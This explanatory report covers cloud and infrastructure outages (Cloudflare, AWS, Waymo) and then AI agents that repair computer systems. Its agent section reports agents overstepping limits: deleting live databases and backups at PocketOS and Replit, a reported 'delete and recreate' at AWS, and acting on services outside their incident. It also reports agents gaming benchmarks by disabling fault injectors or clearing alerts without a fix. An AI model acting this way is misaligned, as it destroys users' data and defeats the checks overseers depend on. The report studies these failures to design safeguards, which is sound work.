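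On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets around the Bay Area, and Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams.

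The queue arithmetic supports reducing the fleet early, and doing so probably kept the number of stranded cars down. But the November pause is only weak evidence of how quickly Waymo would act in another sudden blackout, because storms are forecast, unlike the substation fire.

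## The Cloudflare and Amazon cloud outages of autumn 2025

In the autumn of 2025, two large suppliers of internet infrastructure had outages within a month of each other. On 19–20 October, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers and databases, disrupted banking apps, airlines and Amazon's own warehouses. On 18 November, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic between websites and their visitors, returned error pages for much of that traffic. The AWS outage involved only conventional automation, while Cloudflare's involved a machine-learning system. But the Cloudflare fault lay in the software that loaded the model's settings.

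### Why so many firms share a few suppliers

A bank that ran all its own computers would have to buy enough for its busiest day and leave many idle on other days. A cloud provider spreads that cost over many customers and can rent any of them extra servers within minutes. A very large network can also absorb denial-of-service attacks that would overwhelm a single bank. In these attacks, thousands of hijacked devices are used to flood a website with traffic.

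In the survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 46% of financial firms used AWS, and the top three cloud providers served more than 80%. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports similar concentration for AI systems, with three companies making up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named.

Firms can also depend on a cloud provider indirectly, through their AI suppliers. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of firms built AI tools on models from outside suppliers, most often OpenAI. Tom's Guide (2025) reported trouble signing in to OpenAI's services during the AWS outage, so a bank that rented nothing from AWS could still have lost access to an AI tool that day.

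### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or an automated program sent it. Customers use the scores to decide what to block. Cloudflare lists the model's features, the traits it uses to calculate the score, in a file that it regenerates every five minutes and sends to its whole network to respond quickly to new kinds of bot.

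Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November. The change let database users see the details of a second, underlying set of tables. The query that built the feature list did not specify which set to use, so it began to return duplicates. To save time, the software on each machine reserved memory for at most 200 features, which seemed ample because the model used about 60. The new list exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it.

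Cloudflare's published numbers are not quite consistent. It says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120. Elsewhere it says the query's output more than doubled, so the increase was presumably larger.

The network then failed and recovered unpredictably, because Cloudflare was applying the permission change gradually across the database. The database produced a new file every five minutes, and the file was bad if it came from a part that already had the change. Once the whole database had the change, every file was bad and the network stayed down.

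An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in customers' traffic. Cloudflare's staff needed about two more hours to find the cause. The service kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal software fault, and other companies had recently suffered very large attacks, so staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it runs entirely on other companies' equipment. This was a coincidence, but it suggested that someone was attacking both the network and the status page.

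In hindsight, the five-minute cycle was a clue because it matched a scheduled job. A chart of errors against the times of recent file updates might have revealed the connection, even if nobody had anticipated that particular fault.

At 13:05 staff moved two affected products onto an older version of the traffic software. This reduced the damage because the same fault did less harm in the older version, whereas Knight Capital's rollback had made its failure worse. By 13:37 staff were confident that the feature file had caused the outage. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new feature files. They then put an earlier file into the distribution queue by hand and restarted the traffic software, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

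*Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on ThousandEyes' own internet monitoring, supports the main points. It puts the start of the outage at about 11:30 and reports that Cloudflare's servers were reachable but returned errors.

Two checks could have stopped the file without anyone foreseeing the database change. One would reject any new file whose number of features differed from the previous file's by more than, say, 20%. The other would send each new file to 1% of machines first and wait a minute to see whether they crashed. This would delay every response to a new bot by a minute, but that would do much less harm than three hours of errors.

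### What failing open would have cost

If the software had failed open, it would have let traffic through without a score. For most websites that would have been far better than an error page, but some customers rely on the scores to block programs that try stolen passwords.

Suppose a shop's website gets 1,000 requests a minute from people and normally blocks 450 a minute from bots. Over three hours, failing closed turns away 180,000 requests from people, while failing open admits 81,000 from bots. If each bot request is a login attempt with a stolen password, and one in 1,000 succeeds, attackers get into 81 accounts. A clothing shop might accept that risk, but a bank might prefer to close its website.

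Failing closed was right for one of the products affected by Cloudflare's outage. Cloudflare Access checks people's identities before letting them into their employers' systems. During the outage most new logins failed, but nobody whose check failed got into those systems.

The older traffic software kept running but still caused real people to be blocked. It gave every request a score of zero, and customers had set rules to block requests with low scores as bots. This was silent degradation, because the software reported no errors. To fail open properly, it would have had to mark the score as missing, and customers would have needed a rule for missing scores.

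The best option was probably to keep using the last file that had worked. That file would have been a few minutes old at the start of the outage and about three hours old at the end, so the only drawback would have been a slower response to new bots. Staff restored service in much the same way, by hand. Engineers would need an alarm on the file's age, because otherwise they might not notice when it goes out of date.

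Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the choice between failing open and failing closed as a trade-off between security and reliability. The December 5 outage came less than three weeks after the first. TechInformed reports that it also followed a security change, which exposed an old bug in the traffic software that had not crashed in November. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the outage affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

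### Two automated processes race at Amazon

The AWS outage began with DynamoDB, a database that customers use and many of AWS's own services need. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and uses software to update them as machines join, fail or reach capacity.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two parts of that software. A Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines each name should point to. Three identical Enactors, in separate groups of data centres, put the plans into effect. Late on 19 October, two of the Enactors (here A and B) interfered with each other:

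1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran unusually slowly.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied the latest to every name.
3. Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main name for the Northern Virginia region. Its check was now out of date, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. Enactor B finished by deleting plans much older than its own. One of them was the plan that A had just put into effect, so the name no longer pointed to any address.

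Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which the processes act. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply later plans, so the automation could not repair the damage. AWS had installed three Enactors to make updates more reliable, but the race could not have happened with only one.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, nothing could open a new connection to DynamoDB in the region through that name. Engineers identified the DNS record as the cause after 50 minutes. Before they could restore it, they had to make temporary repairs to some internal tools that the outage had broken. They restored the record at 2:25 a.m.

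Customers could not report problems through AWS's support site during this time. The site had moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, which the bypass did not cover, and the site locked out legitimate users.

### Failures after the database came back

The database was unreachable for just over two and a half hours, but by AWS's count the whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours because systems failed while they were recovering.

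| System | Pacific time | What went wrong | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server management | 2:25–5:28 a.m. | Too many servers tried to reconnect at once | Limited new work and restarted machines selectively |
| Network configuration | 5:28–10:36 a.m. | A backlog left new servers without connections | Reduced the load |
| Load balancers | 5:30 a.m.–2:09 p.m. | Health checks removed working capacity | Switched off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. |
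| Limits on requests | 11:23 a.m.–1:50 p.m. | Limits imposed earlier still blocked some requests | Relaxed them gradually |

AWS manages its physical servers through leases, short-term registrations that a management system has to keep renewing. Renewal needs the DynamoDB database, so leases expired during the outage. Servers already running customers' programs kept running them, but AWS could not start new programs on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB recovered, the management system tried to restore leases across the region, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

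Suppose the management system can restore 100 leases a minute, and each attempt expires after five minutes. If 10,000 servers are waiting, only the first 500 get a lease in time. If the system also works through the expired attempts, it stays busy but restores almost no leases. If engineers instead empty the queue and then admit 90 servers a minute, every server has a lease in less than two hours.

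AWS did much the same. It had no established procedure for this failure, so engineers moved cautiously and tried several other remedies first. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which cleared their queues. All the leases were back 74 minutes later. Failures without an established procedure are also a hard test for AI agents that repair computer systems.

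That repair let AWS start new servers again, but each server needed a network configuration, and the system that distributes these configurations had hours of delayed changes to process. Many new servers therefore started without a working connection.

Load balancers, which share traffic among servers, then began to send traffic to these unfinished servers. Automatic health checks removed some that did not respond, then put them back a few minutes later when they were working. This switching overloaded the checking system, and its delayed results made whole groups of data centres look unhealthy. The automation moved traffic away from them, although many of the machines were working. If an application runs in three of these groups, each able to carry 40% of its peak traffic, wrongly removing one leaves capacity for only 80% of that peak.

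At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off this automatic failover, and the working machines came back into service. If a group of data centres had really failed in the next four and a half hours, traffic might have kept going to it. This was a reasonable risk, because by then the health checks were doing more damage than the faults they were meant to catch.

Automation also harmed Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data. When a Redshift machine's credentials expire, software replaces the machine. During the outage the credentials expired, no replacements could start, and the affected databases stopped answering queries. Engineers intervened at 6:45 a.m. to stop the backlog of replacements from growing, but did not restore the last databases until 4:05 a.m. the next day, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

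Engineers slowed background jobs in Lambda, which runs small programs on demand, so that the remaining capacity could serve requests that people were waiting on.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

The server-management system stayed overloaded after the database fault was gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern metastable failure. A trigger, such as a sudden rise in requests or a loss of machines, starts the overload, and a feedback loop keeps the load above capacity after the trigger has ended.

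A common feedback loop is the retry storm. Programs that get no answer within a few seconds usually send their request again. This works well when a single request is lost, but when a server is slow because it is overloaded, every retry adds to its load.

Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A short spike to 120 delays its answers, so programs start to retry, and the retries add to the load. When the spike ends, new requests fall back to 80 a second, but retries bring the total to 150, so each request is sent 1.875 times on average.

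| Stage | New requests per second | Load with retries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 80 | 80 | Normal service |
| After the spike | 80 | 150 | Still overloaded |
| Staff block a quarter of new requests | 60 | 113 | Still overloaded |
| Staff block more | 50 | 94 | The queue starts to shrink |
| The queue is empty | 50 | 50 | Retries stop |
| Staff readmit requests gradually | 80 | 80 | Normal service |

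Removing the trigger is not enough, and neither is a modest cut. If C is the capacity and w is the largest factor by which retries can multiply the load, the service is certain to recover only when new requests stay below

$$L_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C}{w} = \frac{100}{1.875} \approx 53$$

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) derives this threshold and a version for feedback that reduces capacity. It also shows that speed matters, because the service recovers without help if the spike ends before retries have multiplied the load by 100/80, or 1.25.

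The service in the example could avoid metastable failure by accepting at most 53 requests a second, but that would leave nearly half its capacity idle. To handle 80 safely, it would need capacity for more than 150. Limiting retries would be cheaper. If programs may send at most one retry for every five new requests, 80 new requests a second can't produce a load above 96. Charapko (2024), who co-wrote both papers, accepts running above the threshold if operators understand the workload, design against triggers and protect vulnerable components.

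Feedback can also reduce capacity. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database, which slows so much that its answers arrive too late to refill the cache.

"Metastable Failures in the Wild" describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports and adding one case from inside Twitter. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and operators cut the load directly in more than 55%. The longest, at IBM in 2021, lasted over three days. The sample contains only failures severe enough for a public report, and the researchers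 used their judgement to classify some of them because the reports gave little detail.

Brooker (2021), an engineer who recommends the original paper, says it overstates the novelty of the idea because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of such problems. Southwest's crew backlog in 2022 supports his view, because it continued after the storm that triggered it had passed, until the airline cut its schedule.

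### How much of the two outages was metastable

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) lists the AWS outage among metastable failures and says it spread through 141 AWS services, but the label fits only part of the outage. The empty DNS record was an ordinary fault that lasted until somebody repaired it. The collapse of the server-management system, which AWS called "congestive collapse", fits the definition well. The load balancers are a mixed case, because the health checks created a self-reinforcing loop but the backlog that triggered it remained. The list also wrongly gives a 2022 Slack outage a duration of 73.53 hours, which is Huang and colleagues' figure for the IBM failure.

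Most of the Cloudflare outage was not metastable either, because bad files kept arriving until staff stopped them. But a smaller failure followed the repair, from 14:40 to 15:30, when people who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's control panel all tried at once and their retries overloaded it. Cloudflare responded by adding capacity, whereas AWS had cut the load. Adding capacity works only when spare machines are available and can start without the system that has failed.

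Bronson and colleagues called protection against unknown metastable failures an open problem. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues made some progress by using simple queueing models to narrow down the dangerous conditions, then testing those conditions in more detailed simulations and emulated services. They demonstrated the method on a simple example, but such a model can find only feedback loops that someone has included in it.

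### Banks, warehouses and AI services

The AWS outage reached financial firms on several continents. TechInformed's *Major AWS outage in US-EAST-1 disrupts Canva, Lloyds Bank, Coinbase* reports failures at Lloyds and Halifax in Britain. Those banks and Bank of Scotland, part of the same group, took several hours to restore their online services, according to the IET's *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure*. *Coinbase, Robinhood down as Amazon outage briefly cripples the internet* (Weiss, 2025) describes disruption at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Robinhood, an online broker. Financial Institutions News reports that the outage also affected the London Stock Exchange Group's data services, and Retail Banker International reports intermittent problems for ANZ customers in Australia.

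Built In's *AWS Went Down* lists Delta, United Airlines and Instacart among the transport and logistics companies affected. Amazon's own deliveries also ran late. GeekWire quotes an anonymous post by a warehouse worker who had waited ten hours for the system to come back. Such posts are weak evidence of the scale of the disruption, but Amazon's delivery network runs on AWS. The Paypers' *AWS outage disrupts global apps and services* reports that the AI company Perplexity also lost service. Coinbase and Anthropic's Claude.ai were unavailable during Cloudflare's December outage.

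Some customers kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions and could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. If a bank switches to a copy that is missing the last minute of payments because of such a lag, a customer may be able to spend the same money twice.

Using a second provider can reduce or increase downtime, depending on how a firm uses it. Suppose two providers are each down for 10 hours a year, at independent times. A service that can run entirely on either one is down for less than a minute a year. A service that keeps its database with one and its login system with the other needs both, so it is down for about 20 hours. PublicTechnology reported an outage at Microsoft only a week after the AWS one, which reportedly affected organisations including Heathrow Airport and NatWest.

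### Repairs to the providers' automation

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition before turning them back on. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, to slow incoming work when queues grow, and to test the recovery of the server-management system regularly. The limits on capacity removal and incoming work are probably the most valuable changes, because they work whatever triggers a failure, while fixing the race condition removes only one possible trigger.

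Cloudflare said after the November outage that it would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more kill switches, and prevent error reports from consuming too much computing power. *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, announces that Cloudflare has completed a larger programme, which includes Snapstone, a tool for safer configuration changes. Where possible, Cloudflare now uses the last configuration that worked, and its teams have decided for each product whether it should otherwise fail open or closed.

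The accounts of the repairs come from Cloudflare and Amazon themselves, and outsiders can test few of the repairs before the next failure. British financial regulators gained some oversight of AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle in July 2026, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations*.

### Outages with published causes in 2026

Two of the failures that Cloudflare has publicly explained in 2026 had narrower causes. On 22 January, an error in automated routing policy caused a router in Miami to announce routes it should have kept private. In the other incident, a software change altered the order of records in Cloudflare's DNS answers, and some users' devices could no longer look up addresses. Both began with a routine change, as the November outage had.

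AWS promises a public summary after any failure with broad and significant effects on customers. In July 2026, the latest summary was still the one for the October 2025 outage, which suggests that AWS had no comparable failure in the next nine months. Smaller failures may not have met the threshold for a summary.

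## AI agents that repair computer systems

Engineers restored AWS largely by hand after its October 2025 outage, but technology companies now offer AI agents for such work. A repair agent is a language model connected to tools for inspecting and changing a running computer system. Its main attraction is speed, but the main danger is that it can destroy data before anyone can intervene.

Coding agents are general tools for writing and changing software. In the best-known accidents, engineers had given one access to a live system. Researchers have tested both coding agents and agents built specifically for repair.

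### From alert to repair

Suppose customers of a payment service start seeing errors. A repair agent reads the alerts, measurements such as the error rate, and each program's activity logs. It finds that the errors began two minutes after an update to the program that checks card numbers, and proposes the update as the cause. It then chooses an action, such as restoring the previous version, and checks whether payments succeed again.

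Operators decide how many of these steps to hand over to an agent. An agent that only diagnoses problems can waste engineers' time but can't break anything. If it also recommends repairs, it can do harm when somebody follows bad advice. If it makes repairs unsupervised, nobody has a chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Arun Malik, 2026) describes a repair system for cloud networks in which an AI agent can have five levels of authority. At the first level, the agent suggests repairs and a person carries them out. At the second, the agent acts once a person approves. At the third, it acts alone, with a review afterwards. At the fourth, it handles approved kinds of incident without anyone's involvement, and at the fifth it can also refine its own procedures. An agent gains authority through a sustained good record, and the system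 automatically lowers its authority over any kind of incident in which it fails too often.

### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, customers in one of AWS's two mainland China regions lost access to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking their AWS spending. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon confirmed to Reuters that a cost-management feature had failed, and replied to the Financial Times in a public statement. The table compares the newspaper's account with Amazon's, including what Amazon told reporters.

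| Question | People cited by the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it last? | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What did Kiro do? | It chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | No comment on this in the public statement |
| What permissions did it have? | The same as a human operator, with no second approval | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| What was the cause? | Engineers let the agent act without intervention | User error, specifically misconfigured access controls |
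| Was there a second incident? | Yes, involving an older tool, Amazon Q Developer | It did not affect a customer-facing AWS service |

Both sides agree that engineers were using Kiro, that permissions were too broad and that one service failed in one region. They disagree about whether to blame the AI, but their explanations are compatible. The permissions made a deletion possible and, if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon argues, correctly, that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action, but this doesn't show whether an engineer with the same permissions would have been as likely to delete a live environment. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures in its statement.

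Amazon told the newspaper that "in both instances" the cause was user error, then stated publicly that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". These statements seem to conflict, but both could be true if the second event affected only an internal system.

After the December outage, Amazon began requiring a second person to review access to live systems. This suggests that nobody had previously been required to check a destructive action before it ran. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that the new requirement is hard to reconcile with blaming the user. The argument is weak, because peer review is also a sensible remedy for human error.

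### The shopping site in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes a six-hour outage that blocked checkout, account access and prices for millions of customers. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting to discuss the document.

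Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Wharton quotes the company as saying that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon's claim about the cause holds only if the engineer's decision counts as the cause and the agent's advice as background.

In a blog post, the software company Docker blames AI-written code for outages on 2 and 5 March, which it says led to about 120,000 and 6.3 million lost orders respectively. Amazon disputes that explanation, and the accounts don't establish that AI caused the six-hour outage.

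If Amazon's account is right, the agent had the lowest level of authority, and a person still made a damaging change on its advice. Human approval offers little protection when the approver sees only the agent's summary. It would have helped to show the wiki page's date beside the advice, or to compare the page with the live system. Amazon responded by requiring more reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes.

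### PocketOS and its backups

In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that makes rental management software. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding program Cursor, had misinterpreted a routine task. The outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS and its customers lost reservations and records. The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated, so some details may be wrong.

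A person can't notice and stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, so either someone has to approve it beforehand or there has to be a copy that it doesn't erase.

More copies of the data don't help if the agent can reach them all. A replica, a second database that repeats every change made to the first, protects against a broken disk but also repeats a deletion within seconds. Three separate backups give no more protection than one if the agent can delete them all with the same password. A protected backup is kept in an account whose credentials the agent never holds, under storage rules that prevent anyone from deleting it for a set period, such as 30 days.

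How well a company recovers also depends on how old its backup is and how quickly staff can restore it. With one backup a day, a deletion destroys 12 hours of new records on average. If the database holds 2 terabytes and staff can restore 100 megabytes a second, copying alone takes about five and a half hours. Staff should practise a full restoration, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

Restoring an old copy can create new errors too. *DART* (2026), a paper on how agents can recover from failed steps, concludes that saved states are necessary but not sufficient when later work depends on the step being undone. If a shop restores its database to its state at noon, the orders placed at 12:30 vanish from it, although the warehouse may already have shipped them. Similarly, Knight Capital's rollback made its failure worse because conditions had changed since the old version last ran safely.

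### Rebuilding reported accidents

News reports of such accidents rarely establish the cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the reported causes by rebuilding 96 incidents offline, some more than once. Of the 108 rebuilds, 106 had a control version designed to be almost identical but without the hazard blamed in the report.

One rebuild was based on a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In the rebuild, the agent had to fix a bug in a project whose tests used the live database, so running the tests, a normal step, erased the real records. Current models erased the records in about half of the runs. The records survived in all 15 control runs, where the tests used a temporary database.

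Across all the rebuilds, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18–33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. This is good evidence that the hazards matter, but the rates don't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday work, because the researchers put a known trap in every run. On a subset of 63 rebuilds, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15–35% for the other five.

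The researchers also catalogued 72 incidents that caused harm in real use. In 62 of them, nobody attacked the agent. Data loss was the most common harm (32 cases), and the most common cause was acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy.

### The first benchmarks

Three benchmarks from 2025 established how repair agents are measured. One of them, OpenRCA, tests only diagnosis. An agent receives recorded measurements and logs from a 30-minute period and must identify which component failed, why and when. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, report that each period contains about 2 gigabytes of data, far more than a model can read at once. The best methods published before their paper solved 34–47% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the runs they observed, the benchmark's own agent often did not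 examine every file and tended to pick the first anomaly it found.

Gopal and Krishnan used mistakes made on one computer system to write rules for telling faults apart. The rules raised the share of cases solved on a second system from 14% to 36%. But the two systems had the same layout and the same kinds of fault, so the result doesn't show that the rules would help with an unfamiliar failure.

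An agent's correct diagnosis may be a lucky guess. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a finding from OpenRCA's successor that many correct answers were not based on the evidence.

AIOpsLab and ITBench went further by letting agents change a live test system. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) identifies serious flaws in both. Agents could find and disable the programs that created the faults. In ITBench, a simple loop that kept restarting programs could pass 8 of 18 repair problems by clearing the alert without fixing the defect.

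### Unfamiliar faults

SREGym tests agents on 90 problems that are harder to cheat on. It is named after site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping online services running. In each problem, the researchers introduce one or more defects, such as a wrong network setting or a failing disk, into a live test application. The agent has 30 minutes to explain the cause and repair the application. Software checks whether the application has recovered, and a separate language model grades the diagnosis against a checklist.

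Each agent tried each problem three times. "Both" in the table means a correct diagnosis and a successful repair in the same run.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis | Repair | Both | Both, problems from older benchmarks | Both, new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 76% | 61% | 61% | 28% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 79% | 55% | 64% | 18% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70% | 64% | 53% | 58% | 15% |
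| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40% | 40% | 27% | 28% | 10% |

All four agents did much worse on new kinds of failure, the closest these tests come to unanticipated failures. When a disk returned occasional errors, neither Stratus nor Claude Code suggested checking the disk in any of three runs, and both blamed the application. In the metastable failures, where overload continues after its trigger is gone, no agent identified both of the interacting causes.

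The size of the drop is uncertain because only 13 problems were of new kinds. When the researchers added harmless disturbances as distractions, Claude Code's success on those problems rose from 11 of 39 runs (28%) to 19 (49%). Distractions are unlikely to make a problem easier, so chance probably accounts for much of the change. On the full set of 90 problems, distractions made every agent's diagnoses worse.

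Even after a wrong diagnosis, agents repaired the system in 22–62% of cases, depending on the agent and the distractions. Some applied a standard remedy for a familiar symptom, and others kept trying fixes until one worked. Both approaches are acceptable if failed attempts are harmless, but on a live system a failed attempt can cause further damage.

### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) tested agents in conditions closer to a difficult shift. About 60 faults appeared over an hour, with around six active at a time, and the agent got a turn every two minutes. Linking alerts to a fault, locating the cause and repairing it each earned a third of the credit.

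The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, earning almost all of its points in the first two stages. It used fixed rules to group the alerts and a language model to diagnose them and plan repairs. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the benchmark removed them. A conventional program that matched each alert to a fixed response repaired 2.4% and came second overall.

None of the agents attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test environment, but 35% of one agent's actions affected services outside the incident it was working on. With the model Kimi K2.5, five of nine agents left users with more errors and delays than taking no action would have, compared with only one agent with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each combination ran once on each of three applications, so small differences mean little.

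The 2.4% figure understates the agents' ability. Most faults lasted only four to twelve minutes, so an agent had a few turns at most. When one agent faced five faults that lasted until the end of the run, it repaired half of them, compared with 0.6% in the main test. The researchers also kept the cost below $8 a run, and stronger models exist than the two they tested.

### What simulated faults leave out

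The mix of faults in SRE-Marathon is based on serious incidents at one cloud provider in 2020–21. The test applications have 11 to 41 component services, far fewer than a large provider runs, and their code is public, so models may have seen it in training. Each fault also has a known cause, while investigators of a real outage may never agree on one.

The most important omission is permanent damage. Tian and colleagues accepted a fault into their catalogue only if the system recovered after they removed it, and a separate software layer blocked the most destructive commands. These rules are reasonable for a repeatable test, but they exclude accidents like the one at PocketOS. The score therefore measures how well an agent repairs systems but not how often it would destroy something.

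### When 90% correct is a bad bargain

Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year, and each hour of outage costs $20,000. Its engineers take two hours to repair each one, so the incidents cost $4 million a year. An agent would take five minutes on each and repair 90 of the 100 correctly, so those 90 would cost $150,000.

If each of the ten wrong repairs permanently deletes data and costs $1 million, the agent's total is $10.15 million, more than twice the engineers' total. If the company can instead undo each wrong repair and finish the job by hand for $50,000, the agent's total is $650,000, even though it is equally accurate in both cases.

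Let C be the cost of an incident that people repair, A the cost when the agent repairs it correctly, and E the cost when the agent gets it wrong. The agent saves money if its error rate q satisfies

$$q < \frac{C - A}{E - A}$$

In the example, C is $40,000 and A is about $1,700. The agent has to be wrong less than 3.8% of the time to be worth using if its errors are irreversible, but it could be wrong 79% of the time and still save money if they are reversible. Making errors reversible may be easier than making the agent more accurate.

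The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent because it assumes that people never make things worse, and Knight's staff did. C should include the damage from human mistakes.

### Limiting the damage

An agent needs to read much more of a system than it changes, so it can have broad read access with only narrow permission to act. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security system in which the model can only pick from a closed list of actions. Ordinary software converts each choice into a prepared command and checks every detail, so the model never writes a command itself. According to the paper, a mistaken response in an industrial system could trip a relay or stop a controller. However, the right repair for an unanticipated failure may not be on the list, in which case a person has to take over.

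Wang, Alam and colleagues reconstructed accidents and found that asking the user to confirm actions eliminated the harm wherever they tried it. But their simulated user approved only actions requested in the task, and an engineer tired from answering dozens of requests in a night would be less reliable. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence also helped, cutting harm to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while a note of the same length that left out the hazard barely helped. However, someone must already know about the hazard to write such a warning.

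Agents should try reversible actions first and save settings before changing them. Clark and colleagues attribute Stratus's high repair rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try again. Software can make even a deletion temporarily reversible by hiding the data immediately and waiting a week to erase it.

Staged changes limit the harm from a repair that looks right but isn't. An agent can try the repair on one server first, as Knight could have done with its rollback. This doesn't work for a database that all the servers share, so changes to shared systems need stricter approval.

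A person or a separate program should check the agent's work, preferably by doing what a customer does, such as making a small test payment. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research, recommends verifying agents' actions against the live system. Rerunning the model is a poorer check. The Azure system requires several separate runs of a model to produce the same answer for critical decisions, but they may all make the same mistake if they use the same outdated wiki page.

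A time limit stops an agent from making a long series of unsuccessful changes. In one SRE-Marathon run, Claude Code identified the affected service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark rejected. It reached the correct remedy, a rollback, too late. The Azure system passes an incident to a person when an agent fails to respond in time, has low confidence or meets an unusual pattern. Before a handover, the agent should stop making changes and list those it has made, so that the engineer knows how the system has been altered.

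Agents might also learn to contain their own mistakes. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) present software that detects an agent's error, guides the agent through recovery and writes a rule to block similar errors. They report that each step succeeded more than 90% of the time in their own tests. If an agent deleted data, such a rule could prevent a similar deletion, but restoring the data would still require a backup.

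### When delay costs more than error

The case for unsupervised repair is strongest when failures spread faster than people can respond. Arun Malik argues that network failures can cascade within seconds, while people need minutes or hours to investigate. The number of incidents also grows with the network, and a company can't hire engineers at the same rate.

He reports that the Azure system resolves more than 90% of well-understood incidents without human help, in minutes instead of hours. It made unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, and customers noticed none of these repairs. These are a company's figures for its own system, and the paper gives no incident counts. The system decides which incidents it can handle and leaves novel failures to people, so the 90% excludes many of the hardest cases.

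The result is still plausible because many network repairs are easy to reverse. Suppose 50 identical routers share traffic, each at 70% of its capacity, and one seems to be corrupting data. Taking it out of service raises the load on the others to about 71%, and the agent can put it back within seconds, so acting immediately makes sense even if the agent is wrong half the time.

Before removing a router, the agent must confirm that the network will still have enough capacity without it. The agent also needs a limit on how many routers it can remove. Otherwise a faulty measurement could lead it to switch off most of the network, much as AWS's health checks removed working servers.

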